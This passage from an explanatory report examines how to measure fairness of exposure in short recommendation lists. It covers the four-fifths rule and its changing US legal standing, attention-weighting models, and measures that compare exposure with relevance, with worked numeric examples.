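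No single list in the shop can pass the four-fifths rule if it has fewer than five places. If a list has three places and one B item, B's selection rate for that list is 5% and A's is 2.5%, which is less than four-fifths of B's rate. If it has no B item, B's rate is zero and the list also fails. The shortest list that passes has one B item and four A items. Auditors can therefore apply the rule only to pooled counts.

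Even then, the result depends on the eligible pool. B's selection rate is 0.71 of A's over the whole catalogue, but A's rate is 0.71 of B's over the candidate sets of the earlier example. Under the same rule, the same lists therefore show adverse impact against B with the first pool and against A with the second.

The Guidelines cover an employer with three vacancies and 100 applicants, which weakens the objection that a recommender has too few places to fill. Unlike that employer, a recommender fills its three places again for every user, and users' clicks may shape later rankings. A shortfall that an employer might tolerate in one round of hiring can therefore grow in a recommender.

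The 0.8 threshold comes from employment law, and nothing about attention or sales makes a disparity become harmful at that point. Deldjoo and colleagues reviewed more than 160 publications on fair recommendation and found that most did not make clear which moral claim they were addressing or who was making it. Borrowing a legal threshold can hide the same omission. It also tends to omit the later steps of the legal test, in which the employer may justify the practice. For a recommender, the nearest equivalent of that justification is evidence that B's items suit fewer users.

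Defenders of the rule can reply that a ratio threshold is at least comparable across systems. A limit of 5 percentage points on the difference lets a shop with three places exclude B, but fails a shop with 20 places for a gap of 6.25 points. A ratio treats the two consistently. It also gives regulators and the public a number to follow from year to year, and a threshold fixed in advance stops a platform from deciding after the audit how much disparity is acceptable.

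That is a good argument for the ratio but a weaker one for 0.8, since any fixed threshold would offer the same protection. Two platforms' ratios are also comparable only if both count the same places and start from the same kind of pool. A threshold of 0.8 is adequate for triggering closer investigation if the auditor also publishes the counts, the list length and the pool, but passing it does not show that a platform treats the groups equally.

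### US legal standing in 2026

The rule is losing its legal basis. The idea behind it, disparate impact, dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer in that case required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, although neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

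In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which opposes disparate-impact liability. According to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, the order directs the EEOC to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, including by dismissing lawsuits. The firm expects this to make it harder for the agency to pursue hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally.

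On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Guidelines were unconstitutional. It objected that they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. Under the opinion, disparate impact would remain only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. Selection procedures would be presumed job-related, and plaintiffs would have to prove that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity.

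A similar objection applies to a recommender with a target ratio. A shop that must reach a ratio of 0.8 can get there by promoting items because of their group label. The requirement to identify a specific cause also matters. In the two-stage example, a complaint about the ranking model would fail because that model favoured B.

One day after the opinion, the Department of Transportation limited its rules to intentional discrimination, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). Those rules implement Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money.

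The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The government's regulatory agenda had projected that the change would take effect in January 2027. The change applies only to the EEOC, which said in a statement quoted by the National Law Review that the action "would not impact other agencies' interpretation and application" of the Guidelines.

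The same day, the commission ended a 60-year-old requirement for larger employers to report their workers' race and gender each year. WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the dispute. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas argued that employers who expect scrutiny of their disparities have an incentive to manage the numbers, even through illegal quotas. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, cited a waste company accused of routinely rejecting qualified women as drivers. Its reports had shown one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years. Kotagal's example shows why the counts should still be collected, even if Lucas's concern is a reason not to turn a ratio into a target.

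Disparate-impact liability remains in Title VII, and an agency cannot repeal a statute. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) made this point to employers before the vote, and *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) reports experts' advice to keep analysing adverse impact. Workers can still sue, and courts do not have to accept the Office of Legal Counsel's reading. The vote also does not repeal Local Law 144, which defines its own impact ratio.

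None of these employment rules gives the shop's sellers a claim to more placements. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes, so it could apply to a company that uses a ranked list to choose whom to interview. The four-fifths rule is only an analogy when applied to sellers, musicians and authors.

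## Weighting positions by attention

Selection rates do not account for position. To measure exposure, an auditor must weight each position using an attention model, which is a set of assumptions about how people read a list.

*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), a survey, describes the usual way to compare two groups. Applied to counts of placements, it becomes:

exposure per item = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₖwₖ) ÷ the group's number of items

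group exposure ratio = B's exposure per item ÷ A's exposure per item

Here p₁ is the number of first places the group holds and w₁ is the weight of a first place, and so on down the list. Statistical parity requires a ratio of 1. Doubling every weight leaves the ratio unchanged, so most papers set the first weight to 1. For more than two groups, *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) divides the lowest exposure per item in any group by the highest.

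### Four models of attention

The simplest model gives every displayed position a weight of 1. *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2023) reviews eight measures, six of which use equal weights in their basic form. Equal weights are reasonable when three products sit side by side on one screen, but less so when the user has to scroll to reach the third.

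The logarithmic discount comes from DCG, the unscaled version of the NDCG score for ranking quality:

wᵢ = 1 ÷ log₂(i + 1)

The first three weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.50, and the tenth is still 0.29. The formula is a convention and does not describe any particular behaviour, but researchers still use it, for example in *What's in a Query* (2025). *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2021) lists a variant that divides by log₂ i, or by 1 if that is larger. This gives the first two positions the same weight, so it makes no correction for position in a list of two.

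A geometric discount does describe behaviour. The user looks at the first item, then moves on to each next one with a fixed probability γ, called patience:

wᵢ = γ^(i − 1)

With a patience of 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. In an endless list, a user with this patience would look at two items on average, and a user with a patience of 0.8 would look at five. Rampisela and colleagues cite one study that used 0.8 and another that used 0.5. Some papers use the same Greek letter for the probability of stopping instead. In the shop, the exposure ratio is 0.61 if 0.8 is the patience, but 0.28 if it is the probability of stopping.

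In these three models the weight depends only on the position. The cascade model also considers what the user has already seen. A user reads from the top and stops on finding something satisfactory, so an item below a good one gets less attention than an item below a poor one. The *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020), which describes a shared test for research groups, uses this version to measure authors' exposure:

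wᵢ = γ^(i − 1) × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sᵢ₋₁)

Here s₁ is the chance that the first item satisfies the user, s₂ is the chance that the second does, and so on. Suppose γ is 1, so that users stop only when an item satisfies them. If each of the first two items satisfies half of the users who see it, a quarter of users reach the third. If each satisfies a tenth, 81% reach it.

The cascade model requires data on which items shared a list. This example assumes that no list in the shop held more than one B item, which is consistent with the position counts. For the same lists, the group exposure ratio is 0.44 if every item satisfies half its viewers, 0.32 if A's items satisfy 70% and B's 30%, and 0.57 if those figures are swapped. B's items mostly appear below A's, so B loses exposure whenever A's items satisfy more viewers. Raj and Ekstrand point out that cascade weights bring relevance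 into the exposure figure even when the fairness measure is not meant to include it. An auditor who wants statistical parity should therefore avoid cascade weights or at least disclose their use.

### How the weights decide the verdict

The shop's 3,000 placements give the following results under models that depend only on position.

| Attention model | Weights | B's share of exposure | Group exposure ratio |
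|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1 | 15.0% | 0.71 |
| Geometric, patience 0.8 | 1, 0.8, 0.64 | 13.2% | 0.61 |
| Logarithmic | 1, 0.63, 0.50 | 12.3% | 0.56 |
| Geometric, patience 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 10.0% | 0.44 |
| First position only | 1, 0, 0 | 5.0% | 0.21 |

*Equity of Attention* (2018) includes the last model because of services such as Uber, which by default presents only the top match.

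B's share of the total weight is 5 percentage points below its share of the catalogue with equal weights and 7.7 points below with logarithmic weights. Gómez, Boratto and Salamó (2022), in *Provider Fairness Across Continents in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, call the first gap disparate visibility and the second disparate exposure.

Any weights that never increase down the list give the shop a ratio between 0.21 and 0.71, so B fails the four-fifths test under all of them. If the shop gives B 50 of A's third places, the ratio is exactly 0.80 with equal weights, 0.63 with logarithmic weights and 0.48 with a patience of 0.5. Whether the shop passes then depends on an assumption about users' attention that may not have been checked.

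The weights can also reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose the shop tests a new recommender that gives B 150 first places, 100 second and 100 third. B has 350 placements instead of 450, but three times as many first places. With equal weights, the new system is worse for B, at a ratio of 0.53 against the old system's 0.71. With a patience of 0.5, it is better, at 0.59 against 0.44. With logarithmic weights, the two systems tie at 0.56, because a first place counts as much as two third places.

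Short lists are especially sensitive to the choice of weights because each position carries a large share of the total exposure. Under logarithmic weights, swapping the top two items in a list of three moves 17% of the list's exposure from one item to the other. In a list of 100, it moves less than 2%. An auditor of short lists should publish the number of placements each group has in each position, so that readers can apply any weights. Results for equal weights and for the first position alone are also useful, but they don't always give the lowest and highest possible ratios. If a group is best represented in second place, for example, its highest ratio may come from counting only the top two positions, with equal weight.

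### Weight on positions that nobody sees

Each of these formulas also gives a weight to the fiftieth position, or the thousandth. This matters because researchers often use rankings much longer than the lists users see. For example, Raj and Ekstrand (2023) generated 1,000 book recommendations per user in *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems*.

Suppose an auditor calculates exposure over the shop's full ranking of 100 items, although each user sees only the top three. The logarithmic weights for all 100 positions add up to 20.94, and the top three account for 2.13 of that. The three visible positions therefore carry about 10% of the weight, and the other 90% goes to items that got no attention.

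If B's undisplayed items are distributed evenly over positions 4 to 100, the group exposure ratio rises from 0.56 to 0.96, and the disparity nearly disappears. Even if the shop displayed no B items, the ratio would be 0.91, still above four-fifths.

A steeper discount reduces the effect of the mistake. With a patience of 0.5, the top three positions hold 87.5% of the weight, and the ratio rises only from 0.44 to 0.51. But a patience of 0.8 leaves more than half the weight below the third position. The same mistake occurs on a smaller scale when a researcher evaluates lists of ten for an app that shows three. Under logarithmic weights, the top three then hold only 47% of the total.

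Setting the weight to zero below the last displayed position fixes this. *Equity of Attention* does so with its geometric weights, and the TREC track sets to zero the chance that a user continues past the end of the list. Where users can scroll for more, the cut-off should be based on records of how far they scroll.

### Estimating the weights

An auditor with access to the platform's data can estimate the weights instead of assuming them. Most methods start from a simple model of clicks:

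chance of a click = chance that the user looks × chance that the user wants the item after looking

Click rates in an ordinary ranking reflect both position and item quality, because better items are usually placed higher. If the platform shuffles the list randomly, every position holds equally good items on average. Each position's weight is then its click rate divided by the click rate at the first position.

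*A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) measured position bias using shuffled recommendations. Over five months, a recommendation service delivered about 10 million article recommendations, in lists of six, to users of the digital library Sowiport and the reference manager JabRef, and shuffled about half of them. On Sowiport, users clicked 0.189% of the shuffled articles in first position, against 0.123% across all positions, so the first position got 53% more clicks than it would have without position bias. On JabRef, the rates were 1.276% and 0.683%, so the first position got 87% more.

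These figures imply that the average position got 65% as much attention as the first on Sowiport and 54% as much on JabRef. Logarithmic weights over six positions average 55%, which fits JabRef well but is too steep for Sowiport. A patience of 0.5 gives an average of 33%, which is far too steep for either. If attention fell geometrically, the patience would be about 0.82 on Sowiport and 0.74 on JabRef. For the shop, those values give ratios of 0.62 and 0.58.

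Clicks at a given position rose by 29% on average when shuffling put the article the algorithm ranked most relevant there, and they rose even at the bottom of the list. Some users evidently read all six titles, which is evidence against a model in which users look only at the first position in lists like these.

Estimates of attention by position are harder to interpret when the order of items isn't shuffled. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), an experiment on a platform for short-term work, found that the chance of a user marking a recommendation as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points from position 1 to position 16. The experiment varied which recommendations appeared but not their order, so the paper describes the decline without attributing all of it to position. An auditor who used the decline as attention weights would mistake some of the lower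 items' weaker appeal for a lack of attention.

*LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) tries to separate the two without an experiment. A language model scores how relevant each item is, and the method compares click rates only between items with the same score:

wᵢ = click rate at position i for items with score s ÷ click rate at position 1 for items with score s

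It then averages the result over all scores. This avoids showing users a shuffled list, but it works only if the scores capture everything that makes an item attractive. If the ranking model uses information that the language model's scores leave out, such as the quality of a photograph, items high in the list will still be more attractive than their scores indicate, and the estimated weights will fall too steeply.

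### Carousels, grids and feeds

The usual discounts come from research on web search, where results form a single column. Streaming services mostly use carousels, which are rows of items that users swipe sideways. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, analysed recordings of 87 people's eye movements as they chose films from ten such rows, each showing five films at a time. The table gives the results for the top row over 2,375 screens.

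| Position in row | Screens on which the user looked at it | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 101 |
| Second | 79% | 74 |
| Third | 80% | 62 |
| Fourth | 82% | 47 |
| Fifth | 84% | 39 |

Attention rose slightly towards the right, while clicks fell by more than half. The films were in order of popularity, which probably explains much of the fall in clicks. If the shop's three products were the first three in such a row, the group exposure ratio would be 0.68 with weights based on attention, close to the equal-weights figure, and 0.60 with weights based on clicks.

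The study also gives reason to doubt the click model. The researchers randomized the order of the rows, so once a user had looked at a film in a given column, it should have been equally likely to get a click in any row. But in the second column, users clicked 3.9% of the films they looked at in the top row and only 1.3% in the sixth. Kang and colleagues compare this to trust bias, in which people click high results partly because they trust the ranking. If that is the cause, weights estimated from clicks would include trust as well as attention. However, every participant saw the same 30 screens, so the appeal of particular films may account for some of the difference.

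de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues (2025), in *Riding the Carousel*, used the same recordings to study what happens after a swipe. The next five films replace the first five all at once, and users tend to start with the one on the right, where they were already looking. The ninth film in the row got more looks than the tenth, and both got more than the sixth, which any discount by rank would favour. The participants used desktop computers and were mostly in their twenties and thirties, so phone users may behave differently.

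In a grid, attention tends to fall more slowly than in a single column, and users skip whole rows. Raj and Ekstrand's study of grids models the slower fall by multiplying the geometric weight by a factor β for each new row, with a default of 1.9. For a user with a patience of 0.5, if the shop's three products fit in one row, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the group exposure ratio is 0.44. On a phone with room for only two columns, the same recommendations have a ratio of 0.56, because the third product starts a new row and its weight rises to 0.475. The disparity therefore depends on the width of the screen.

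One study tested browsing models for grid layouts on book recommendations from four algorithms, grouping books by their authors' gender. Fairness scores changed with the layout, the number of columns and the assumed browsing behaviour. On one of the study's two measures, which scores each list separately, the algorithms ranked in a different order with geometric weights than with cascade weights. The study did not observe how people read the grids, so it does not show which browsing model is right.

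Short-video feeds depart further from the search-page pattern, because a user who likes a video usually keeps scrolling. *A Probabilistic Position Bias Model for Short-Video Recommendation Feeds* (Jeunen, 2023) assumes that each user arrives with a scrolling budget, the number of videos they will scroll through before leaving. The weight of position i is the probability that the budget is at least i. Budgets follow a power law, so most are small and a few are very large. On data from a large social media platform, this model matched actual exposure better than existing ones. It also allows weights to differ between users, so the third position has more weight for someone who scrolls for an hour than for someone who watches two videos.

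Some lists may not have an adequate model. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) considers rankings in which items affect one another's visibility in ways that existing models don't cover. Its method avoids showing those rankings so that the platform can still estimate the exposure it gives.

### Exposure, income and retention

Even a perfect measure of attention may not capture what a provider needs. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) observes that standard exposure measures assume every provider wants the same thing, although some may need purchases more than views. It proposes scoring each provider's gain as a weighted mix of exposure and purchases, with exposure alone as a special case.

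Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, argue that the value of a view also depends on its context. A restaurant gains more from appearing to nearby users at dinner time than in mid-afternoon, and a news story is worth most when it is new. They define income broadly, to include orders and other benefits as well as revenue:

income = exposure × income per unit of exposure

For two groups, the income ratio is therefore the exposure ratio multiplied by the ratio of income per unit of exposure. If the exposure ratio of B to A is 0.56 and B's items earn 20% less per unit of exposure, B's items earn about 0.45 times as much as A's on average.

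The ranking algorithms were tested in simulations with lists of five and logarithmic weights. The relevance scores came from two standard search datasets, and the changes in income over time came from the logs of an advertising company and an online shop. The goal was to make income proportional to relevance. On the smaller dataset, with relevance known, the new algorithm reduced the unfairness score to 1.21, compared with 1.34 for the best existing method and 24.18 for ranking by relevance alone. It also reduced ranking quality for users by about 12%.

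These results are weaker evidence against exposure than they seem. All the competing fairness methods were adapted to target income as well, so comparing them doesn't show how unequal incomes would be if a platform equalised exposure. Documents were also matched to income histories arbitrarily, so the simulations can't show whether real providers with equal exposure earn very different amounts.

*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case about retention, meaning whether people stay on a platform. On a large Japanese dating service, users with few matches were much more likely to leave within a month, and the first few matches made the most difference. The researchers built an algorithm that directs matches to the people whose chance of staying would rise most. They compared it with random lists, an algorithm that maximises total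 matches, and FairCo, which gives people exposure in proportion to their expected matches.

In a simulation with 2,000 artificial users and lists of five, the new algorithm kept the most users but produced only about 70% as many matches as the match-maximising algorithm. FairCo produced nearly as many matches as an ideal version of the new algorithm but spread them without regard to how many each person needed to stay. In a second simulation, based on the dating service's records, matches were rare, and FairCo and random lists kept far fewer users than the new algorithm and fewer than the match-maximising one.

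The finding that fair exposure does not guarantee retention is credible, since neither FairCo nor random ranking is designed to improve retention. But the simulations assume that matches cause people to stay. Active users probably both get more matches and log in more often, so the real effect of an extra match may be smaller than assumed. Retention is also more the platform's goal than the user's, and someone who leaves a dating service because they have found a partner counts as a loss. An algorithm that optimises retention may give little exposure to people who would stay anyway, and they would have grounds to complain.

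## Comparing exposure with relevance

Under logarithmic weights, group B supplies 20% of the shop's items but gets 12.3% of the exposure, which is a shortfall under statistical parity. If few users want B's items, though, 12.3% may be as much exposure as those items merit, so an auditor also needs to compare each group's exposure with its relevance.

### Exposure per unit of relevance

Sorting items by relevance usually serves the user best. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) question whether this is enough when a person's livelihood or a product's sales depend on being seen. In their example, a site shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job. A relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant. The three men score slightly higher than the three women, so the men take the top three positions.

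| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 | 0.77, 0.76, 0.75 |
| Average relevance | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Average exposure (logarithmic weights) | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Exposure ÷ relevance | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The women are 4% less relevant on average and get 45% less exposure. (Singh and Joachims put the loss at 30%, but their own weights imply 45%.) To allow for the difference in relevance, an auditor can divide each group's exposure per item by its average relevance and then compare the groups:

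exposure-to-relevance ratio = (women's exposure ÷ women's relevance) ÷ (men's exposure ÷ men's relevance) = 0.57

A ratio of 1 means exposure is in line with relevance. The plain exposure ratio is 0.55, and relevance explains almost none of the disparity. Based on relevance, the women would be due 49% of the total exposure, but they get 36%.

Singh and Joachims use the term "disparate treatment" for a departure from this standard, although in American employment law it means intentional discrimination. Their disparate impact measure uses expected clicks (exposure multiplied by relevance) instead of exposure. For the six applicants, this gives a ratio of 0.55. If the site showed employers only the top three profiles, the women would get no exposure and no clicks, so both ratios would be zero.

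*Equity of Attention* defends proportionality with the principle of equity from economics and psychology, which holds that people's rewards should match their contributions. Because of position bias, even a perfectly accurate ranking can fail to meet this standard, and if many users see the same order, the same items get too little attention each time.

### When the relevance scores are biased

The ratio is only as accurate as the relevance scores used to compute it. With two groups, the number of items cancels out, and the ratio becomes B's exposure over A's, divided by B's relevance over A's. The ratio is 0.42 if B accounts for 25% of the relevance in the shop. It rises to 1.03 if B accounts for 12%, its share of past purchases in the earlier example, which means B gets slightly more exposure than its relevance warrants.

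Suppose B's true share of relevance is 25%, but the shop's model gives every B item half the score it should. The measured ratio doubles from 0.42 to 0.85 and would pass a four-fifths test, so the same bias that may have pushed B down the list also makes its low position look justified.

Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the women's slightly lower relevance might exist only because 3% of employers are biased against women, and that their method does not address this. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) objects more broadly that researchers use relevance as a stand-in for "worthiness", a concept they leave undefined. It notes that factors outside the data can also determine the right exposure. The Rooney Rule, for example, requires American football teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs.

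An audit can instead leave relevance out. *Equity of Attention* recommends equal attention when a platform suspects bias in its ranking and cannot confidently correct it, and when the items are not answers to a search, as with candidates on an election website. In most other audits it makes sense to publish the ratio both with and without relevance, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the relevance scores. For the shop, the ratio is 0.56 without relevance and 0.42 with it, if B has 25% of the relevance.

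### Why a fixed short list misses the target

Proportional exposure is nearly impossible in a single list. The shop has 100 items and three places, so 97 items get no attention in any one list. Exposure could be proportional only if all 97 had no relevance. Equally relevant items also can't share a position.

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, replace proportionality with a different principle: items of the same relevance should get the same exposure on average when the same request is repeated. The target comes from an imaginary ideal system that knows which items are relevant, puts them all at the top and shuffles them each time. An item's target exposure is what it would get on average from that system. The loss measures how far the real system departs from it:

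loss = sum over all items of (expected exposure − target exposure)²

Suppose a ranking has one place and three candidate items. X and Y are equally relevant, and Z is irrelevant. The ideal system shows X and Y half the time each, so their target exposures are 0.5 each and Z's is 0.

| What the system shows | Exposure of X, Y, Z | Loss | Users who see a relevant item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
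| X or Y at random | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Any of the three at random | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17 | 67% |
| Always Z | 0, 0, 1 | 1.50 | 0% |

Any fixed order that puts a relevant item first has a loss of 0.5, because one relevant item gets half a view too many and the other gets half a view too few. Shuffling X and Y removes the loss without making users worse off. In the third row, however, a system that wastes a third of its recommendations on an irrelevant item scores better than one that always shows a relevant item.

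To see the reason, expand the square:

loss = disparity − relevance + constant

Disparity is the sum of the squared exposures, and the relevance term is twice the sum of each exposure multiplied by its target. The loss is disparity minus the relevance term, plus a constant that is 0.5 here. Always showing X gives a loss of 1 − 1 + 0.5, while drawing at random from all three items gives 0.33 − 0.67 + 0.5. The random draw reduces the relevance term by 0.33 and disparity by 0.67, so its loss is lower. Diaz and colleagues publish the two terms separately, which lets readers see when recommendations are poor despite a low loss.

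The loss of a fixed list depends on how many relevant items it leaves out. If m items are equally relevant, the list has k places and users look at every place, the loss is:

k × (1 − k ÷ m)

With ten relevant items, the loss per place is 0.9 in a list of one, 0.7 in a list of three and zero in a list of ten. A longer list may not remove all the loss, because attention usually falls with each place down the list. Suppose three relevant items fill a list of three and users have a patience of 0.5. The items' exposures are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the target for each is 0.58, so a fixed order still has a loss of 0.29.

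### Rotation and random draws

A platform can meet these targets over many lists even though it can't meet them in one. *Equity of Attention* does this by adding up each item's attention and relevance over a series of lists, which it calls amortisation. Both quantities are on a scale from 0 to 1. If A_i is the total attention that item i has received and R_i is its total relevance, then:

unfairness = |A₁ − R₁| + |A₂ − R₂| + … + |A_n − R_n|

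In a simple example, a platform has two equally relevant items and one place to show them, and attention and relevance each add up to 1 per list. After one list, the item shown has an attention of 1 and a relevance of 0.5, while the other has an attention of 0 and a relevance of 0.5, so the unfairness is 1. If the platform shows the other item next, each item has a total attention of 1 and a total relevance of 1, and the unfairness returns to zero. If it shows the same item in 100 lists, the unfairness is 100. Because unfairness can grow with the number of lists, an auditor has to divide it by that number before comparing audits of different lengths.

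If every item receives attention in proportion to its relevance, so does every group, because a group's totals are the sums of its items' attention and relevance. The reverse is not true, since a group could receive attention in proportion to its relevance while one seller in the group gets all of it.

The algorithm orders each new list to minimize the running total of unfairness while keeping quality, measured by NDCG relative to the original order, at or above a set floor. If the floor is 1, the platform can only reorder ties, and if the floor is 0, it can use any order.

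The same floor restricts short lists far more than long ones. With a floor of 0.95, a site that shows all six applicants in Singh and Joachims's example can use any order, because even the exact reverse scores 0.98. If the site shows only one applicant, showing the top woman instead of the top man scores 0.952, but showing the second woman scores 0.936, so the three men and the top woman can take turns while the other two women never appear. A platform that copies its floor from an evaluation with long lists may therefore prevent the rotation it wants.

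Diaz and colleagues object that amortisation adds up attention across different requests. A camping stove that loses views in searches for stoves could recover them in searches for saucepans, where fewer people want it. Their measure avoids this by scoring each request separately. *What's in a Query* also uses cumulative totals, and adjusts each list without knowing which searches will follow. An item that has received too little attention may therefore wait a long time for another suitable search.

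The alternative is stochastic ranking, in which the system draws each list at random. Diaz and colleagues tested a version called Plackett–Luce sampling. It fills one place at a time, as in Bower and colleagues' remedy, but an item's weight is its score raised to a power α. If two items score 0.8 and 0.4, the better one comes first half the time when α is 0, two thirds of the time when α is 1, and eight ninths of the time when α is 3. Larger values of α bring the system closer to a fixed order.

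The tests compared sampling by score with a method that swaps random pairs of items and ignores the scores. They used search systems from a 2004 evaluation and two film recommenders, with 50 draws for each ranking. More randomness reduced both disparity and relevance, but at every level of disparity, sampling by score kept more relevance than random swaps did.

Training a model to reduce the expected exposure loss also helped. On a set of 10,000 web searches, it achieved a 3.9% better overall trade-off than conventional training. To stand in for demographic groups, the researchers divided the pages into three groups by PageRank, a measure of how many important pages link to them. When the goal was equal exposure for the three groups, the conventional models scored 0.112 and 0.108, and a model trained for that goal scored 0.178.

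Users lose more when the items differ more in relevance. Suppose a site shows three of the six applicants at a time. To give the women their 49% of exposure, it shows the three men in 51% of lists and the three women in the rest. The average relevance of the profiles shown falls from 0.79 to 0.775, or about 2%. With one place and two items with relevance of 0.9 and 0.3, proportional exposure sends a quarter of users to the weaker item, and average relevance falls from 0.9 to 0.75, or 17%.

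In that second case, the better item would get every view under Diaz and colleagues' target if the two items had different relevance grades. Their principle equalises exposure only among items of the same grade, so the result can depend on where the grade boundaries fall. If all six applicants are graded "relevant", each should get the same exposure. But if every hundredth of a point is a separate grade, the original order is already ideal, and a site with three places could leave out all the women and still meet the target.

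With either remedy, one user may get a weaker list than another who made the same request, even if the lists are good on average. Rotation balances exposure exactly within a few lists but requires a record of how much exposure each item has already received. Random draws don't need this record but can give one item more exposure by chance, especially when there are few requests.

### Relevance known only for the items shown

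In practice, a shop learns which items suit a user from clicks and purchases. If it shows the user only three of 100 items, it gets no evidence about whether the other 97 suit them.

When a list has no B items, the auditor can't tell whether B deserved exposure. B's exposure and observed relevance are both zero, so their ratio is undefined. Pooling lists produces a number, but it can be meaningless. Suppose users click on 10% of the items they see from each group, and the auditor counts clicks as relevance. B's 450 placements bring 45 clicks and A's 2,550 bring 255. If all placements are weighted equally, B has 15% of the exposure and 15% of the apparent relevance, so the ratio is 1. If the shop cut B to 100 placements and gave the rest to A, B would get 10 clicks, A would get 290, and the ratio would still be 1.

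With equal weights and relevance measured by clicks, the placements cancel:

exposure-to-relevance ratio = A's click rate ÷ B's click rate

The result measures how attractive the displayed items were, not how often the shop displayed them. It is still useful. If users click on 12% of B's displayed items and 10% of A's, the ratio of A's rate to B's is 0.83, which suggests that the shop shows B's items only when they are unusually good. But an auditor would be wrong to present that ratio as a comparison of exposure with merit.

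Using the recommender's predicted scores fills the gaps in the data but makes the audit circular. *Equity of Attention* uses predictions because they are the best evidence available, and assumes they are proportional to true relevance. Rampisela points out that the fairness score then depends on how well the model predicts, and that two systems with different predictions are no longer comparable. Scoring both with one model's predictions makes them comparable again, but the auditor must still decide which model to trust.

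Rampisela's thesis includes a 2025 study of measures that combine exposure with relevance, including versions of amortised attention and expected exposure loss. These measures score individual items instead of groups, but they use the same data as the group ratios. The study checked their formulas and then applied them to four recommenders on music, cosmetics, video and film data, with and without adjustments for fairness.

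Some measures gave no result. One version of amortised attention rescales the position weights by dividing by k − 1, so it is undefined for a list of one item. Two other measures cannot be computed if any item in the catalogue is relevant to no user, and they returned no score for any system on any of the four datasets.

Some measures can change sharply depending on how the auditor treats missing data. Suppose a user has five items to choose from and sees two, both relevant. If the auditor counts the three unseen items as irrelevant, as is usual, the amortised attention measure gives 0.2 on a scale where 0 is fair and 1 is unfair. If all three are in fact relevant, it gives 0.8 for the same recommendations.

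The direction of the error depends on the measure. When the researchers relabelled up to ten unseen items per user as relevant, the amortised attention scores indicated less fairness, while the scores of some other measures indicated more. The scores were steadiest on the film data, where the typical user had 46 relevant items, compared with eight or fewer in the other datasets. Expected exposure loss seemed stable only because its scores rarely moved far from zero. Once the researchers rescaled it, it also indicated less fairness as they added relevant items.

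Scores near zero were a wider problem. On the film data, every system scored between 0.008 and 0.009 on amortised attention, which looks almost perfectly fair. When each user's score was rescaled so that 0 was the fairest result possible for that user and 1 the least fair, the same systems scored between 0.83 and 0.91. The original versions of four of the measures stayed at or below 0.25 even for a deliberately unfair ranking. The rescaling is reliable only for a single list per user with relevance recorded as yes or no, which excludes the randomised systems that some of these measures were designed to assess.

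The study also found that several measures reward something other than fair exposure. When each user gets one fixed list, amortised attention and expected exposure loss give their best scores when the list holds as many relevant items as possible, so they mostly agreed with ordinary accuracy scores. Another measure divides each relevant item's exposure by its relevance and compares the results in pairs. After the researchers corrected it to ignore positions that users can't see, it gave its best score when no relevant items were shown, because all of them then had the same exposure of zero. No measure in the study reliably reflected both relevance and fair exposure.

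### Pairwise comparison

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment to avoid some of the missing data in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*. For a small share of requests to a large recommender at Google, they picked two of the user's candidates at random and showed them in positions two and three, also in random order. If the user clicked on one, the researchers recorded the choice and checked which item the ranking model had scored higher. Because the pairs and their order were random, the clicks did not depend on where the model would have placed the items.

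Pairwise accuracy is the probability that the model scores a clicked item above an unclicked one. A model is fair in this sense if its accuracy is the same whichever group the clicked item belongs to. The comparison is between clicked items that users engaged with equally, for example by spending the same amount of time on them, so that a group can't benefit from misleading headlines.

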